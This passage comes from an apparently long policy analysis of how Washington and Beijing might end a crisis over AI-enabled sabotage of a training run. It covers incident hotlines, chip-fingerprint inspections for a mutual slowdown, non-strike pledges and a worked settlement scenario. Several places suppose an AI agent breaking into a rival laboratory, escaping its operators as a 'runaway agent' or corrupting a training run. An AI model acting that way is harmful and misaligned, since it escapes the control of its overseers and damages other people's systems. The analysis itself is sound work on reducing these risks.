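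The United States has brought Taiwan into another conflict before. In January 1950, President Truman said the United States would not get involved in China's civil war. But when war broke out in Korea that June, he sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait within days, fearing that either side of the strait might take advantage while the United States was distracted.

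## Agreements and channels that could end such a crisis

Washington and Beijing would find a sabotage crisis easiest to end in its first weeks, before it spread to Taiwan and either leader made promises in public. Even then, they could fail because they misunderstood what had happened, distrusted each other's promises or feared another attack. Proposals exist to address each of these obstacles, but some would undermine others.

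### Hotlines and the AI-incident channel

During the Cuban missile crisis, the letter in which Khrushchev first suggested a way out took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The superpowers set up a direct teletype link the following year. The United States and China have had a line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but a hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

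Military contacts have improved since then. The two armed forces held their fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed safety at sea in Shanghai about two weeks later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China cancelled meetings in the same maritime series in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It might do so again if a sabotage crisis came to involve Taiwan.

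The two countries have also begun to talk about AI itself. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first meeting took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents.

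The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text refers to AI and promises the exchange "in November", as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference in terms could cause trouble if one government came to think the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

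The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Beijing could use it to warn that a Chinese AI agent had broken into an American laboratory. Neither government has said publicly that the channel is also for accusing the other of sabotage, or that the other would have to reply.

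EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the planned US-China channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Governments cannot use a hotline to share incidents that companies have not yet reported to them, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but investigators may need weeks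 to tell which one caused a training run to fail.

An alert's usefulness also depends on how believable it is. In the earlier example of a strange login, the chances were about 26 per cent for a hostile state, 26 per cent for a runaway agent and 47 per cent for an ordinary fault. Suppose China is the only suspect and reports that one of its agents has escaped. If it would report a real escape 80 per cent of the time and falsely report one to cover up sabotage 20 per cent of the time, the chance of sabotage falls from 26 to 20 per cent. But if it would use the false report 60 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 43 per cent, because the report has ruled out an ordinary fault. The channel would therefore work best if both governments had already used it honestly for small incidents.

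It is unclear whether the second meeting took place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. No report of the meeting seems to have appeared by 3 December, though that doesn't mean it was cancelled.

The choice of delegates will affect how useful the talks are. When the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Finance officials now lead the dialogue, and they may be the wrong people to discuss malicious code in a training run. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a leaders' agreement yields "a channel rather than a process"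 without agencies able to set thresholds and follow up.

Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". An intelligence service that let an AI agent corrupt a rival's model might claim it had taken no major military action.

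### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

Better information would not reassure a sabotaged state that expects the saboteur to overtake it while its AI development is delayed. The obvious bargain is that both countries slow down and the attacks stop. Either country could break the agreement once it was ahead, so each would want to be able to detect cheating early enough to respond.

A large training run is hard to hide completely. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is more than the average power use of 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings and some of the heat, but not whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

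*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether anyone has carried out a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The company would later show inspectors how it had trained its models, and they would check that its account matched the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run had used 2 per cent of a country's chips, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The fingerprints don't reveal the weights, which would partly ease the fear that inspectors would steal secrets. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, so the two countries would also have to trace chips from the factory, including those smuggled into China.

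A limit on computing power also restricts less as methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years under a fixed limit, a company could do what would have taken eight times as much computing power at the start. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or also restrict automated AI research, which is much harder to see from outside.

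How fast inspectors must work depends on how fast cheating changes the balance of power. In the earlier example, where war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points was enough to cause an attack. If secret work moved the balance by 5 points a month, inspectors would have about five months to find it. With a 30 per cent chance of finding it each month, they would miss it about 17 per cent of the time. If automated research moved the balance by 15 points a month, they would have less than two months and would probably miss it.

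The promise to stop sabotage is even harder to check, because a victim can notice an attack but can't confirm that nobody is preparing one. If one suspicious training failure were enough to end the slowdown, an ordinary fault could end it, and so could sabotage by a third country that wanted the two sides to quarrel. The governments would need an agreed way to investigate failures before either declared the bargain broken.

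The United States and China made a similar agreement in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, found a large fall in successful intrusions by Chinese groups, though the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018, a senior National Security Agency official was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A bargain over AI sabotage might last about as long, which would be long enough to get through a crisis but not the whole transition to superintelligence.

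### Promises not to strike

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which is almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would make the promise official doctrine. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like attempts at domination. Alongside these promises, the United States would use intelligence to track China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and build defences for AI and for society as a whole.

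Mazarr grants that trust is too low for the promises to be enough by themselves. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American officials doubt the promise. A modest agreement can still last, even between enemies. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992. Washington and Beijing could exchange lists of protected data centres, although each would be giving the other a list of targets to use if the promise failed.

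Other parts of the proposal could undermine the reassurance. American spying on Chinese AI projects could look like preparation for sabotage. Hiding AI projects would protect them from a strike but make it harder to prove that a slowdown was genuine. Companies could partly resolve this conflict by declaring how much computing power a site contained while concealing its exact layout.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy depends less on Beijing's agreement. It borrows from Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make American AI harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter any new military capabilities that AI gave its rivals. These counters address a state's fear of being at a rival's mercy more directly than protecting laboratories does, but they could themselves look threatening. For example, a missile defence meant to stop an AI-designed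 weapon might also weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

Resilience also includes an ability to retaliate. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to respond with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. A secure means of retaliation gives leaders time, because they don't have to use it before they lose it. It could also make them more willing to use force, so it works best alongside a promise not to attack first.

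### Making an attack less destructive

If sabotage happens anyway, governments can try to limit the harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Delaney, suggest building large data centres far from cities, much as some Cold War strategists hoped to spare cities in a nuclear war. Remote sites would not help a state whose grid failed across a whole region, and moving the data centres already near American and Chinese cities would take years. Isolation might also tempt a state to attack, since it could convince itself that a missile strike would kill hardly anyone.

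They also want states to explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that a cyberattack on an AI project is not mistaken for the start of a general war. This could prevent that mistake, but a rival can also use a precise threat to weigh the retaliation in advance. If Washington said it would answer a corrupted training run only with a cyberattack, Beijing could decide that corrupting a run was worth the retaliation.

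Abecassis's analysis of MAIM implies that a workable regime needs threatened damage worse than a delay and attacks that build up gradually. Both conditions are difficult to meet together. A threat to the power grid might be severe enough to deter, but carrying it out would skip several steps of escalation. A series of small attacks gives the target time to reconsider, but also time to move its AI project underground.

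Neither condition helps unless both governments know what is forbidden. They would have to define the forbidden work clearly enough for a laboratory to tell when it was about to exceed the limit, and set that limit early enough for a rival to notice and respond.

### Should AI projects be hard to attack?

The proposals differ most on how well states should protect their AI projects. MAIM works only if the projects stay vulnerable, since hardening them could leave missiles as the only threat. Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout both try to make attacks fail, so that no one is tempted to start one.

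Each view is right about a different kind of attacker. As before, getting one's way is worth 10, losing a few months 6, subjugation −50 and war −190. Suppose a cyberattack carries a 1 per cent risk of war and a missile strike 20 per cent. Suppose also that good network security cuts a cyberattack's chance of success from 70 to 10 per cent, and that spreading the project over many sites cuts a missile strike's chance from 70 to 30 per cent. The table shows an attacker's expected gain or loss compared with doing nothing.

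| Attack | Attacker that expects subjugation | Attacker that expects to lose a few months |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, ordinary security | +40 | +0.8 |
| Cyberattack, good security | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Missile strike, one site | +5.6 | −37 |
| Missile strike, many sites | −14 | −38 |

Better network security is enough to stop the less frightened attacker, but the one that expects subjugation would switch from hacking to missiles, as MAIM's supporters fear. If the project is also spread over many sites, missiles become a bad choice even for that attacker, which is left with a cyberattack that will probably fail. The most dangerous arrangement is therefore a project with excellent network security in one large building.

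A country might spend years in that position, because it can improve its software much faster than it can build new data centres. A rival that saw the construction might also strike before it was finished. The country could reduce this danger by spreading out its computing power before improving network security, but few companies would agree to leave their networks exposed during construction.

Hardening also removes the restraint that MAIM was supposed to place on the race. Mazarr, who expects gradual progress, can accept this more easily than Hendrycks and Khoja, who fear a sudden lead from automated research. Much of the dispute depends on those forecasts. Without an agreed slowdown, the case for hardening is stronger if Mazarr is right. If he is wrong, a hardened project would need outside inspection so that its rival would not have to attack to stop it.

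### How the corrupted training run could end

Suppose the American laboratory in the opening example restarts its corrupted run from a clean copy and expects to finish three months late. Chinese involvement is still only a suspicion, and no newspaper has the story.

The president sends a trusted envoy to Beijing to ask whether a Chinese system entered this laboratory and whether anyone is still inside. The two governments could arrange the meeting through the AI-incident channel, but the envoy asks in person because a face-to-face conversation leaves less of a record. The question lets Beijing stop the operation without confessing. Beijing might even blame a runaway agent, and Washington could accept that story for now, as long as it didn't treat it as proof.

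The envoy then hands over the times of the intrusions and a sample of the malicious code, but not the intercepted messages that pointed to the Chinese intelligence service. Chinese leaders may need this evidence themselves, since an intelligence officer could have exceeded his orders. The service would also learn from the evidence how it was caught, so Washington shares only details of attacks it has already blocked. If Beijing produces good evidence that another state forged the code, both governments will have avoided a serious mistake.

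Suppose instead that Beijing offers no good explanation and the attacks stop. Washington still wants some penalty, so that Beijing doesn't expect another attack to go unpunished. Suspending sales of Nvidia's H200 would be safe but weak, because China was ordering few of these chips, according to comments Bessent made to CNBC, reported by AsiaOne. Tighter limits on renting American chips abroad would hurt more. Washington tells Beijing privately that the limits will last six months and that it won't retaliate further unless there is another attack. It also agrees not to sabotage Chinese AI.

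China then pauses its largest training run for three months, one month at a time, to offset the time it gained from the attack. Inspectors from a country both sides accept, perhaps Singapore, check a sample of chips, and the United States monitors power use by satellite. If China restarts early, it gains a few weeks at most before Washington can respond. Both countries then limit their largest runs for another six months, with the same inspections on both sides.

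The strongest argument against the deal, which American critics would raise, is that a mutual limit is what the saboteur wanted. The order of the steps only partly answers this objection. China has to give up its gain before the mutual limit begins, and it could have asked for that limit without attacking anyone. China would dislike pausing alone, so it might describe the first three months as a safety review of its own models.

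With the earlier figures, accepting the loss is worth 6 to the United States. Mild retaliation is worth 8 if it doesn't lead to war, but a 1 per cent risk of war lowers its expected value to about 6.02. If a settlement is also worth 8 when it holds, and 5 when it collapses and wastes another month, it is the best choice when it has at least a 34 per cent chance of holding. The talks themselves should carry only a tiny risk of war, though a humiliating leak could raise it.

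Finally, the governments need a statement each can defend at home. They could announce that they will protect AI training from outside interference, pause the largest runs for safety checks and investigate serious incidents together. The president could tell Americans he had protected their laboratories and made China slow down first. Xi could say Washington had accepted equal obligations and ended its restrictions on schedule. The two governments need not use the same words, as the September announcements about "SI" and "AI" showed.

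The public statement should leave out some facts but say nothing false, because hundreds of engineers and officials would know what had happened. If the story came out three months later, each government could say that it had protected an investigation and secured a pause. But if a government had denied the attack, its president might have to abandon the settlement to protect himself politically. Before publishing anything, the envoys should agree on what both governments will say if the secret gets out.
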